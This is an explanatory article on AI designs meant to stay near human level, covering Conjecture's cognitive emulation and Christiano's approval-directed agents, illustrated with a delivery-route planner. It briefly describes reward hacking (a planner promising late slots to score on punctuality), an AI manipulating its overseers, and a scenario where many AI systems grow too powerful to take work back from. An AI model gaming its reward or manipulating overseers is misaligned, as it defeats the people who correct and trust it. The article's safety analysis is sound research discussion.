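# AI systems designed to stay near human level, and whether they can compete

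## What does it mean to keep an AI near human level?

Most AI companies try to make their systems as capable as they can. A smaller group of researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, instead looks for designs with a human-level bound. This is a limit meant to keep a system's abilities close to those of a capable person.

Keeping an AI near human level is attractive mostly because people know from long experience what other people can do and how they go wrong, and the law relies on those limits. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from an AI company, argues that normal regulation will not work for very capable AI because nobody can ensure that such a system stays within the abilities the rules were written for. People can also usually check work that another person could have done.

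"Near human level" is a vaguer target than it sounds, partly because of how a system gets its abilities.

### Three ways to train a route planner

A delivery firm with 200 stops to make tomorrow from one depot has to decide which van makes each stop and in what order. Some customers accept parcels only between certain hours, and the vans hold a limited load. Even with a single van and no time slots, there are 200! possible orders, a number with 375 digits, so neither a dispatcher nor a computer can check them all.

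Suppose the firm wants a machine-learning model to plan the route one stop at a time. At each step the model faces a situation $s$ (where the van is, what time it is, which stops remain) and picks an action $a$ (the next stop). Its policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible next stop. Training methods differ in what they push that policy towards.

Imitation learning trains a model to produce what a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation. The objective is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's action:

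$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{driver}} \mid s)\right]$$

The firm would record where its experienced drivers went next, many thousands of times, and adjust the model until it gives those choices high probability. Travel time appears nowhere in the formula. Amazon and MIT set a task of this kind in a 2021 competition. Amazon's drivers often departed from the routes that the company's software had computed, as *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) recounts, and entrants had to learn from the sequences that experienced drivers really drove. Imitation is also more common than the name suggests. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that object-recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. (Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI, whose ideas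 lie behind much of this subject.)

Outcome-based training rewards a model for the final result, whatever steps led to it. It usually works by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The objective is to maximise the expected final reward $R$, which for the delivery firm might be total driving time with a minus sign in front:

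$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R\right]$$

Routing researchers already train networks this way. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that adds stops one at a time until it has visited them all, and scores only the finished tour, for example by its length. The network trains on 65 million randomly generated problems of 100 stops each, in 6,500 rounds of 10,000, and tries each problem from 100 different starting stops. The training uses no examples from drivers and no explanation of why, say, the twelfth stop was a good choice. If tours with an odd-looking twelfth stop tend to be short, the network becomes more likely to make that choice.

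Process-based training rewards each step because a judge finds the step sensible, without waiting for the result. The objective is to maximise the judge's rating $J$ of the present step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(s, a)\right]$$

Here a dispatcher would look at the van's position, the remaining stops and the proposed next one, and rate the proposal before any van moves. The dispatcher may think ahead, so a high rating can mean "this leaves us an easy afternoon". An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the present reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method from Google DeepMind, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer is the person, or person helped by AI, whose judgement trains or directs the system. The estimate must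 not draw on what actually happened afterwards, because that would bring the outcome back into the training signal.

Feedback on every step is therefore not enough by itself. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses "process supervision" to mean feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning rather than on the final answer. But if training adds up the step scores, the model can still be rewarded for an early step because it makes later steps score well, so the model is again learning from the consequences of its steps.

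People often rely on process outside machine learning. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research non-profit Ought, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by. Ought expects most AI systems to end up somewhere between relying only on process and relying only on outcomes. An AI business adviser, for instance, might imitate decisions that look good in advance and use an opaque predictor of long-term results to break ties.

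### Better routes that are harder to explain

The firm's reason for training on results is that the routes could be better. In *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) used a conventional solver to search for the quickest plan for one real Amazon route. The solver's plan took 172 minutes, while the driver's own route took 177. This is a single example with a small gap, and the driver may have had other reasons for the choice, such as safety or ease. But it shows that copying drivers and minimising travel time are different targets.

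Good routes can also look wrong. UPS plans the day for its 55,000 US drivers with an optimiser called ORION, according to the company's own account, *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. Jack Levis of UPS told the mapping company Esri that ORION may send a driver past three deliveries because the calculation covers the whole day. Drivers hate this. ORION is a hand-built optimiser, so engineers at least know the procedure that produced the instruction. Even then, *RouteExplainer* (2024) argues, a complicated optimisation is hard to reduce to a reason a person can use.

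When engineers use a trained network, they also no longer know the procedure it follows. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared neural planners with a standard solver on problems of 50 customers. The best network came within 1.39% of the best known cost on average, against 1.94% for the solver, but it didn't show which constraint had mattered at a given step or which alternative had come close. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) needed a set of experiments to find out what such networks do. One outcome-trained network built its tours clockwise and another anti-clockwise, and both moved back and forth between the edge of the map and the middle. Nobody had programmed these habits. They came from training on evenly scattered points and made both networks perform badly on clustered ones, so we can say only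 that an outcome-trained planner "could be better" in an unfamiliar town.

Imitation does not make a network readable either. Askari and colleagues had to investigate a third network in the same way, although it had learned from supplied answers instead of tour lengths. By copying its drivers, the firm gets familiar output. Amazon's drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next, and *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) recovers such rules from their routes in a form a dispatcher would recognise. A design can behave in familiar ways without having an understandable mechanism, and vice versa.

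A second worry about training on results is reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. Suppose the planner also sets the delivery slots customers see, and the firm scores it on punctuality. Training could teach it to promise slots so late that no van could miss them.

### One step, one model, or everything the firm runs

Suppose the firm wants to keep the planner at human level. The limit might apply to each single step, so that every next stop is one a good dispatcher could choose or would accept. A route built from 200 such choices can still beat any dispatcher's, because a person planning by hand gets tired and loses track of the afternoon's stops. The limit might instead apply to the model, so that its whole plans are about as good as a good dispatcher's. The planner could then still make brilliant choices that nobody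 can understand, if bad choices elsewhere offset them.

Or the firm might mean the whole system, which is much harder to limit. Even if a model has exactly one dispatcher's skill, the firm can run 1,000 copies overnight, have each plan the 200 stops its own way, and keep the best plan in the morning. That plan would be above human level even though each copy is at human level.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano described the extreme case, in which 10 billion people live alongside 100 billion AI systems, each at about human level. He said that by handing most of the world's work to these systems, people would have created a collective far more powerful than themselves, and might have no way to take the work back if it went wrong. He was discussing systems whose goals differ from people's, but the same number of well-behaved systems would be just as powerful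 together. Limiting one model limits the whole system only if something also limits how many copies run, how fast they run, and how they combine their work. Conjecture's test for its own design is that replacing the people in an organisation with Conjecture's AI systems should not drastically change how the organisation behaves. That seems a reasonable test for replacing ten dispatchers with ten models, but it is less clear what it implies for replacing them with ten thousand.

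### What people can demonstrate and what they can judge

"Human level" can refer to what people can produce or to what they can recognise as good. A dispatcher who would never have found the 172-minute plan can still look at it on a map, check the time slots and see that it beats the usual route. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, cites the common maxim that evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it. If so, a model trained on people's approval can go further than one trained on their demonstrations, because it may find ideas that no person would have had but that people recognise as good. Hubinger also warns that such a model may learn to produce ideas that merely sound convincing, and that it can take people a long time to discover that an idea is bad.

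An AI that learns from demonstrations can end up well below the level of the person it copies. Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. Whether a very strong imitator could instead become dangerous is disputed. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies to six arguments that it would threaten human extinction.

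Human judgement also reaches a limit, though later. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and afterwards called brilliant. As Farquhar and colleagues observe, no human overseer could have predicted how good that move was, so training a program on experts' ratings of each move would not have rewarded it. The drive past three deliveries is a milder case. A driver rating steps from the cab would mark it down, but a dispatcher who can see the whole day's timetable might well approve it. What people can judge therefore depends on the help they have.

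In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests using approval for systems too weak to fool their user and imitation for systems strong enough to copy a person well. He warns that a practical system may be strong in some respects and weak in others, so it might be able to manipulate people while still unable to imitate them.

### Why a safe design might go unused

Hubinger judged 11 safety proposals partly on safety and partly on competitiveness, which has two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a design can be built at a cost close to that of its less safe rivals. Hubinger's test is whether a team with a reasonable lead could adopt the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system works about as well as those rivals, and so whether it would fill the roles that people want advanced AI for.

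The delivery firm would meet both. Random practice problems cost almost nothing, whereas each demonstration takes a driver a day. Team Permission Denied, an entrant in the Amazon competition, reported in *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) that about 6,000 recorded routes were too few for machine learning to beat a simple shortest-route benchmark at predicting what drivers do. The firm's managers would also notice small differences in performance, because they add up. If a planner that copies drivers lost five minutes on each route, a company with 55,000 drivers would pay for some 4,600 extra hours of driving every day.

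A design that loses on either count can be perfectly safe and still make no difference. Hubinger compares it with the proposal to do nothing, which causes no catastrophe itself but leaves everyone else to carry on as before. Christiano similarly told Filan that when handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get it done, people who are uneasy about the results have no good way to opt out, and refusing together is a hard coordination problem. Ought sees the same pressure inside a single system. The system's developers can almost always improve any one measure by training all the parts together on it, but then the parts stop having meanings that a person can inspect.

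That pressure is strongest where results come back quickly, as they do for the delivery firm every evening. Ought argues that data on outcomes is expensive or even impossible to get for a forecast about the next thirty years or a decision about policy, and that a process people trust may be more capable in those cases, as well as safer.

Three proposals apply a human-level bound to AI and aim to keep it worth using. Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is Conjecture's plan to build AI from understandable parts that follow human steps of reasoning. Its bound covers the whole system. Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal in the world, so the bound applies to each step and depends on what the overseer can judge. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. Each step is limited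 to what a person with that help can demonstrate, but supporters hope the whole system will go well beyond any one person.

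## What is cognitive emulation, and what became of it?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in London in April 2022 as a start-up for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a research community that had built open language models, and venture investors funded the company, as Conjecture announced at the time. It first worked largely on interpretability, research into what happens inside neural networks. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer 2022. Conjecture published its proposal on 25 February 2023.

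Conjecture wanted to build systems whose abilities their makers could predict and limit. It thought this was a much simpler problem than building artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual work people do) that shares human values, and a useful step towards solving that problem. It did not claim that the individual ideas were original, and credited Ought and, to a degree, Christiano with similar ones.

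### Copying the reasoning and leaving out the brain

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A chess engine wins by examining millions of positions a second, which no person could do. A CoEm would instead consider a few plausible moves, look a little way ahead and reject the bad ones for reasons a human player would recognise.

Conjecture calls this "logical" emulation, which is close to what programmers usually mean by emulation. An emulator for an old games console runs the console's games on a laptop without copying its chips. Similarly, a step in a CoEm can run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produces what a human reasoner would logically produce and nothing else happens unrecorded in the background. Conjecture calls such hidden activity a "leak". Suppose the delivery firm has a module that estimates how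 long a driver needs at each address. The module leaks if it has also learned to guess customers' ethnicity from their names and adjust its estimates accordingly.

A CoEm differs from a brain upload, or "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's term, which would be a simulation of one particular person's brain. Conjecture wants people to be able to trust a CoEm because they understand the finished system, however its makers produced it. People who think uploads would be safe rely instead on the accuracy of the copy, expecting a faithful upload to act as the person would. The upload would still be as opaque as the original brain.

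A CoEm also needs no brain scan, which is a large practical advantage. But it has only the abilities for which someone has managed to build a part, while an upload would have all the person's abilities, including the ones nobody can explain.

### Keeping a record of the "Magic"

Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when nobody knows how it works. It says this describes most modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition.

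AI companies generally get new abilities by adding Magic, in the form of bigger networks and more computing power. Well-known formulas predict how a model's average error falls as it grows, but not which abilities will appear. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were still finding new abilities in it long after its release. Conjecture worries that a model could become dangerous this way without anyone noticing.

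Conjecture accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but it wants engineers to use as little as possible and to record where and why they use it. The approach is modeled on the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs to bypass the checks has to mark that code with the keyword "unsafe", so anyone tracing a memory fault knows where to look first.

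The comparison is helpful, but it makes cognitive emulation look better than it is. In Rust, the compiler checks everything outside the marked code. A label on a neural network only shows where the network is, and the language model that reads a customer's delivery note may also be able to write a computer virus. How much the label helps depends on what the network can pass on to the rest of the system. If its only possible output is a time between 8:00 and 18:00, it can do little harm whatever goes on inside. But if it writes free text that the next part treats as an instruction, the engineers have bounded very little. Leahy later described the practical method similarly, as using as much ordinary code as possible and bounding the neural parts as tightly as possible.

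Understanding a system today may also not be enough to predict what it will do later. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (2023) gives the example of neuroscientists who fully understand a two-year-old's brain. They could work out what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will do at thirty. This problem is serious for a CoEm that keeps learning while in use. It is much less serious if the parts stay fixed until an engineer changes them, but then the system improves only as fast as the engineers work.

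### As safe as people, for the same reasons

Conjecture's argument rests on people's long experience of one another, which includes building institutions that work. A CoEm should stay within the range of behavior people already know, and when it fails, it should fail as a person might. Conjecture doesn't think people are especially good, or that human thinking would stay sane under all conditions.

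This is the point of Conjecture's test, which is whether CoEms can replace people without drastically changing how an organisation behaves. Conjecture calls this a good way to tell whether a developer is building CoEms or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". If the delivery firm replaced its night dispatcher with a CoEm, the drivers should still get routes they recognise, and the manager should still be able to ask why van 4 starts in the north. The CoEm might overlook a shop's lunch closure on a bad night, but it should not do something that no dispatcher has ever done.

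The test covers only behaviour, so although it can reveal a bad design, passing it doesn't prove that a design is good. A large opaque network that had learned to imitate dispatchers might pass easily, but it would still be entirely Magic.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, commented on the proposal and rejected its premise that we know how to build safe institutions out of people. He argued that we plainly don't, because companies and even AI safety organisations are racing to build dangerous technology. He also pointed out that Conjecture had itself withheld technical details because of that race. Another reader replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than they were in Victorian times. Dai's objection seriously weakens the claim that human-level systems are "broadly beneficial". It has less force against the narrower claim that people know how human organisations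 tend to go wrong but don't know this about an alien kind of intelligence.

The last of Conjecture's principles is that a CoEm should be retargetable, meaning its user can assign it many different tasks. People are fairly retargetable. An employee will do most kinds of work for pay, and speedrunners devote enormous effort to finishing a video game a second faster. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come naturally with human-like thinking. It also expected to be able to leave out most human emotions, values and desires.

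That second expectation fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Conjecture says in a footnote that laws rely on people's emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits as well as limits on their abilities. A dispatcher refuses to send a driver into a flood partly because she would feel terrible afterwards and fears going to prison. A system that reasoned just like her but lacked those feelings could be less safe. Conjecture doesn't say in the proposal which feelings a CoEm can do without.

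The three readers who asked about the two-year-old also asked how anyone would retarget a neighbour who was as clever and powerful as they were. They observed that people usually change each other's incentives rather than their underlying goals. If Conjecture meant only that a CoEm would follow a wide range of instructions, they wanted to know why that was an important safety property.

### Small parts with a person in charge

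Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned these principles into a set of things to avoid. The company would not rely on the most intelligent model available, or use autonomous agents or swarms of them. It would build a library of human-level "macros", small automated routines that use models trained for specific jobs. A person would stay involved while a "meta-system" built a new module for whatever human-level task came up. Each macro would be limited to human level, and Conjecture wanted the same limit to hold for the whole system.

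Conjecture also ruled out using an unsupervised training process to shape a system's behaviour from end to end, because nobody would understand where the resulting goals came from. The delivery firm therefore couldn't train a whole planner on the length of its finished tours, but it could still train a single part, such as one that estimates travel times. If all this worked, Conjecture argued, the main remaining danger would be people deliberately misusing the system. Conjecture said it intended the result to be less powerful than a superintelligence.

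In February 2024 Leahy described the method in a little more detail. Conjecture breaks a task into primitive building blocks, then combines language models with ordinary software to carry out each one. To do this it uses fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) and scaffolding (code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer). Leahy wrote that these hybrids could perform the blocks "with perfect accuracy", and that Conjecture would combine the blocks into more complex tasks.

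Perfection matters here because small errors multiply. If every one of 200 steps must go right, and each independently succeeds with probability $p$, the whole plan succeeds with probability $p^{200}$:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13 \qquad\qquad 0.9999^{200} \approx 0.98$$

A block that works 99% of the time would thus get through the day's 200 stops without a mistake only about one day in eight. Checks and repairs can help a lot, but only with mistakes that the system can detect. There is also experimental evidence on whether difficult work can be divided up like this at all.

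For the delivery firm, a planner on these lines might work as follows:

1. A small language model reads the customers' notes and turns each one into a time slot, so that "we shut for lunch" becomes "not between 12:00 and 14:00". This is Magic, so the engineers label it, and ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't a valid slot.
2. Ordinary code groups the 200 stops into the zones that the drivers already use, and assigns zones to vans until each van is full.
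3. For each van, the planner puts the zones in order and then the stops within each zone. It follows rules that a dispatcher has written down, such as starting at the far end and working back.
4. A checker calculates the arrival times. If a van would miss a slot, the planner tries the dispatcher's usual repairs in turn: moving the stop earlier, swapping two zones, giving the parcel to another van.
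5. If no repair works, the planner stops and asks the dispatcher. It also keeps a log of every step and the rule behind it.

A dispatcher puzzled by the twelfth stop could look up the rule that put it there, change the rule and run the tests again. Nobody can do that with a network trained on tour lengths. But the rule-based routes would be only about as good as the dispatchers' rules, and the firm would probably miss the quicker plans that a conventional solver can find.

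Two of Conjecture's principles conflict on whether a CoEm may use a conventional route solver. Engineers know what every line of the solver does, so it contains no Magic, but it compares far more routes than a person could, so it doesn't follow human reasoning. The routes from UPS's hand-built ORION, for example, can look wrong to drivers. Conjecture could reply that dispatchers already use routing software, so a CoEm may use it too. But then the quality of the routes depends on the software and is no longer limited by the need to resemble human thinking.

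### The roadmap of December 2024

The longest account of the engineering is *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), published at the end of 2024. Leahy and Alfour treat AI as a software engineering problem. They think people want "cognitive software" from it, by which they mean anything you could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well.

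Leahy and Alfour compare current AI development with work on the main product of the database company Oracle. According to a former employee, its code had become so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests over several days. Leahy and Alfour think AI development is worse, because Oracle's programmers could at least test small parts of the code separately. They also worry that neural networks make it harder to assign blame. If a programmer at a social network added a line that hid posts by an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If a neural network learned to do the same thing, the company could say that nobody decided it.

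Their plan has five phases, which they expected to overlap:

| Phase | What it would add | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational infrastructure | Hosting, databases and model access for small AI programs | A platform, tactics.dev, open for people to try |
| 2. Cognitive language design | CTAC, a programming language with language models built in | An early proof of concept, usable on the platform |
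| 3. Horizontal scaling | Many readable routines that build on one another | Some debugging tools in-house, not ready for wider release |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Models that learn chosen facts in a way developers can check | In-house research on fine-tuning |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Programs that follow human reasoning on hard problems | "A fair amount of work", with the method left for a later article |

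CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, is a language that borrows from Ltac, which mathematicians and programmers use to direct the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac has a "try" command that attempts a step in a proof and undoes its effects if it fails. In a delivery planner, a similar command could swap two zones and restore the whole plan if a customer's slot no longer worked, so a programmer wouldn't have to write code to undo the swap. Leahy and Alfour also imagined a "reflect" command, which would let a system examine the record of what it had just done, and a "reify" command, which would turn that record into a reusable routine.

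The third phase is inspired by Voyager, an agent in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft only by writing short JavaScript programs, called "skills". As the tasks get harder, new skills can call old ones. Voyager can therefore learn to do more while the neural network stays the same, and it stores what it learns as text that a programmer can read. People can review a skill before it runs, pause it while it runs, or go through the record afterwards. They can also write skills themselves.

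Leahy and Alfour acknowledge how this goes wrong. Voyager's library contains sensible skills such as "mineCoalOre", but also "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one mining routine and let the user choose the ore and the amount. A firm that let its planner write its own skills could end up with 3,000 of them, each readable, and no one who understood how they worked together. Leahy and Alfour call this the key problem of the phase. They add that a similar system with control of an ordinary computer would be quite unsafe by default, because nothing would limit what it might learn to do. Voyager is a model for only one feature of a CoEm, the readable skills, because the system that writes them is still a large black box.

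Some abilities don't suit code. A routine may need to be fast, write in a certain style, or have some fact available during any task. Developers normally handle this by training the model on many examples, with little control over what else it learns. With "deliberate teaching", they would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check whether the model had learned it and what else had changed, and undo the lesson if it had unwanted effects. If the delivery firm taught its model that a new bridge had opened, it would check that routes now crossed the bridge and that the model hadn't started treating every bridge in town as open to heavy vans.

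Such checks are hard to run on a model that already contains much of the internet. The most ambitious idea in the roadmap is therefore an "empty" language model, which would at first learn patterns but no facts. Developers would then add the facts they wanted one by one, so they would know what had gone into the model and what it had generalised from them. Leahy and Alfour judged this too expensive to pursue, and Leahy told a reader that he couldn't afford the computing cluster or a new research team. The reader suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might be able to start the work.

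Conjecture worked on fine-tuning instead. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and thought they knew how to reach their goal, but they gave no results that outsiders could check.

The fifth phase gets the least detail. Its main example comes from mathematics, where researchers often pass on their tricks for proving things by word of mouth. Turning those intuitions into reusable software would be a major milestone. Explaining how to do this, and what human cognition is, would "have to wait for another day".

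In February 2023, cognitive emulation was Conjecture's whole programme. A year later, Leahy wrote that the company was already working on it with its first business customers. By December 2024 it was the last and most speculative stage of a longer plan, and Leahy wrote that he was most confident about the first three phases. Those phases don't depend on copying human thought and would be useful to almost anyone who builds software around language models.

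### A weaker system that always does the job

In 2023 Conjecture acknowledged that cognitive emulation was "a slower path to get to AGI" and explained this with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a lot of bespoke human work. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and in some sense simpler. Conjecture likened its own approach to Deep Blue. Such an approach gives up training competitiveness, because the system takes longer to build and needs more skilled labour. The comparison also suggests that the finished system would be weaker, so the approach would give up performance competitiveness in general.

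The commercial argument of 2024 is narrower. Leahy wrote that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but that it will do ten simple tasks in order every time if told to, and can repeat any task it can do once. He called this the AI that businesses "actually want to buy", because they want a system that carries out instructions exactly. He claimed performance competitiveness only for routine work where mistakes are expensive, and made no such claim for open-ended or very difficult problems.

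It is plausible as a claim about demand, since the delivery firm would like a planner that never forgets a lunch closure. But if a rival's planner saves five minutes on every route and misses one slot in a thousand, the firm will work out what a missed slot costs and may well accept the occasional miss. The advantage also shrinks as general-purpose models become more reliable, and their makers have good reason to improve them. Leahy mentioned business partners but gave no names, accuracy figures or comparisons with a competing product.

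Leahy and Alfour added that the economy already runs on human thinking, so its institutions would be able to audit a system that thinks the same way. But they wrote that their plan assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. In March 2023, the three readers had asked whether cognitive emulation could compete with Magic or would need governments to ban Magic. Leahy's later answers came close to conceding that it would need a ban. When a reader objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, he replied that this was a political choice and a matter for governance. If the law kept the most powerful systems off the market, a CoEm wouldn't have to beat them.

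### Could anyone have built it?

The most common complaint in 2023 was that Conjecture had said what it wanted but not how to get it. Some readers of its post asked for a concrete research path, or for a single example of an experiment that would belong to the programme. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous authors, one of them a technical safety researcher, called the project "incredibly ambitious" and hard to judge while Conjecture withheld the details. They suggested that Conjecture show the plan to a small group of trusted researchers.

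Conjecture was secretive because its competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One reader couldn't see why a company would hide a method for controlling AI from them, but a method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful, so sharing it might speed up the race. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023) argued that if the system has to stay locked away, outsiders have to take its safety on trust, as they do with black-box models. And news that a new architecture worked might be enough to make others copy it without the same care. Any company that hopes to lead by building something safer in private would face this problem.

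Someone apparently from Conjecture replied to the three readers' questions and promised a follow-up within a couple of weeks. Someone else later asked whether it was still coming. The 2024 roadmap eventually described some of the tools but included little about how to copy human thought.

A second objection uses Conjecture's own chess example against it. A reader rated about 1400, an ordinary club standard, wrote that he does think "if I do this and he does that", but never very far ahead. He sees good moves mostly through an intuition that he trained by solving puzzles and playing a lot of games, and that he can't explain or teach to anyone else. When he learned that AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to check them, he thought it was doing the same thing he was.

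If he is right, a program that plays chess well for human reasons may turn out to be a trained network with a bit of search on top. That would be a much bigger problem for Conjecture than missing details. Its own definition counted intuition as Magic, so it could answer only that engineers should split one large intuition into smaller ones that they can test separately. Some of a dispatcher's intuition can be split this way, since a rule like "avoid the high street on market day" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how much of the rest can be. Leahy acknowledged the general difficulty. He noted that neural networks easily learn to recognise dogs, while writing ordinary code to do it is extremely hard, and that engineers have no theory for predicting which problems are of which kind.

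A third objection comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computing power overtake these systems in the long run. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A reader of Conjecture's proposal made the same point, saying that it resembled the kind of AI people had tried to build before deep learning, which hadn't worked until they switched to Magic.

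Sutton and Conjecture both cite Deep Blue, but to support opposing arguments. Sutton counts its victory as a win for massive search over human understanding of chess, while Conjecture treats it as a laborious hand-built system that AlphaZero surpassed. Both descriptions are fair, since Deep Blue combined enormous search with hand-coded chess knowledge. This combination makes it a reasonable example of how a CoEm might fare. Deep Blue beat everything before it, including the best human player, and then a more general method overtook it.

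Conjecture could answer Sutton in two ways. First, a CoEm would use learned models where hand-written rules fail, unlike the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Second, Sutton's lesson is about which methods end up being the most capable, and Conjecture never claimed that its own would be. The lesson implies that the gap between CoEms and their rivals will widen as computing gets cheaper, which makes the commercial case for CoEms harder every year, but it doesn't show that a CoEm is impossible to build.

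Critics also doubted that Conjecture had the time or the money. One reader expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five years, and thought a human-like alternative would take ten to fifteen. With hundreds or thousands of people and up to billions of dollars, he guessed, it might take two or three years. His estimates for the alternative were for models based on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had said it didn't want to copy. Even so, the company was tiny next to the laboratories whose approach it hoped to replace. It had raised roughly $10 million in 2022, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, and by mid-2023 had at least 22 employees, about a third of whom worked on products.

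Another reader saw hope in the Human Genome Project, because a rival group started years after the public project and finished at about the same time. But the rival group caught up by using a faster technology, and Conjecture described its own path as the slower one.

### What Conjecture released

Conjecture's public products included Verbalize, a transcription service released in early 2023. Conjecture's anonymous critics thought it was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives, though they knew of no detailed test. Verbalize was an ordinary product and did not test cognitive emulation. The tactics.dev platform and the early version of CTAC came closer to doing so, since they let people write the kind of small AI programs that would make up a CoEm.

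The central claims stayed untested in public. Conjecture's posts of 2023 and 2024 report no trial in which a CoEm took over a person's job and the organisation carried on as before. They give no error rates for the building blocks that were supposed to be perfect, and no measurement showing that engineers correctly predicted a system's limits before running it. Leahy said the company was building such systems for customers, which may have been accurate, but outsiders could not tell from his statement whether the idea worked.

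Conjecture also lost staff over the change of direction. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* recounts that many of the company's interpretability researchers left afterwards, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of its best-known work. In February 2024 Conjecture had 20 people.

In March 2026, Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had advised, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

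## How does an approval-directed agent decide what to do?

Conjecture tried to limit an AI by controlling how it reasons. Christiano's approval-directed agent, which he first described in December 2014, places the limit on how the AI chooses each action. He calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

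Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* compares this with an ordinary goal-directed design. The two rules can be written as:

$$\text{goal-directed:}\quad a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\right]$$

$$\text{approval-directed:}\quad a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[V(a)\right]$$

Here $U$ scores how the world turns out, and $V(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of the action itself. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings from the ones he gives. Considering an action "at length" might mean a few hours at his desk. Christiano keeps the time short because a person who reflected for centuries might end up with different priorities or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

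### One van under both rules

Suppose the delivery firm's planner is choosing a van's next stop at 8:30, and has made these estimates:

| Next stop | Rest of the day | Dispatcher's rating, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery next door | 181 minutes | 0.80 |
| Far end of the zone | 174 minutes | 0.90 |
| School, by a street closed to vans until 9:00 | 168 minutes | 0.05 |
| Garden centre across town | 163 minutes | 0.30 |

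If $U$ is negative driving time, the goal-directed planner picks the garden centre. If that stop weren't on the list, it would drive down the closed street. The firm could add closed streets to $U$, but it would also have to think of drivers' breaks, parcels left in the rain and everything else it cares about. The approval-directed planner picks the far end of the zone. It avoids the closed street without a special rule, as long as it can predict that the dispatcher would object.

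Christiano later grouped this design with others as "act-based agents", which follow a person's short-term, or "narrow", preferences about what to do next. Someone watching a game of chess may think castling looks best, want to keep the bishop, want to win, and want a fulfilling life. An act-based agent follows preferences near the start of that list, though Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly where narrow preferences end.

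### How Hugh should rate

Hugh should rate action $a$ higher than action $b$ if he expects $a$ to have better consequences. But giving the best action 1 and every other action 0 can lead Arthur to take dangerous risks. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

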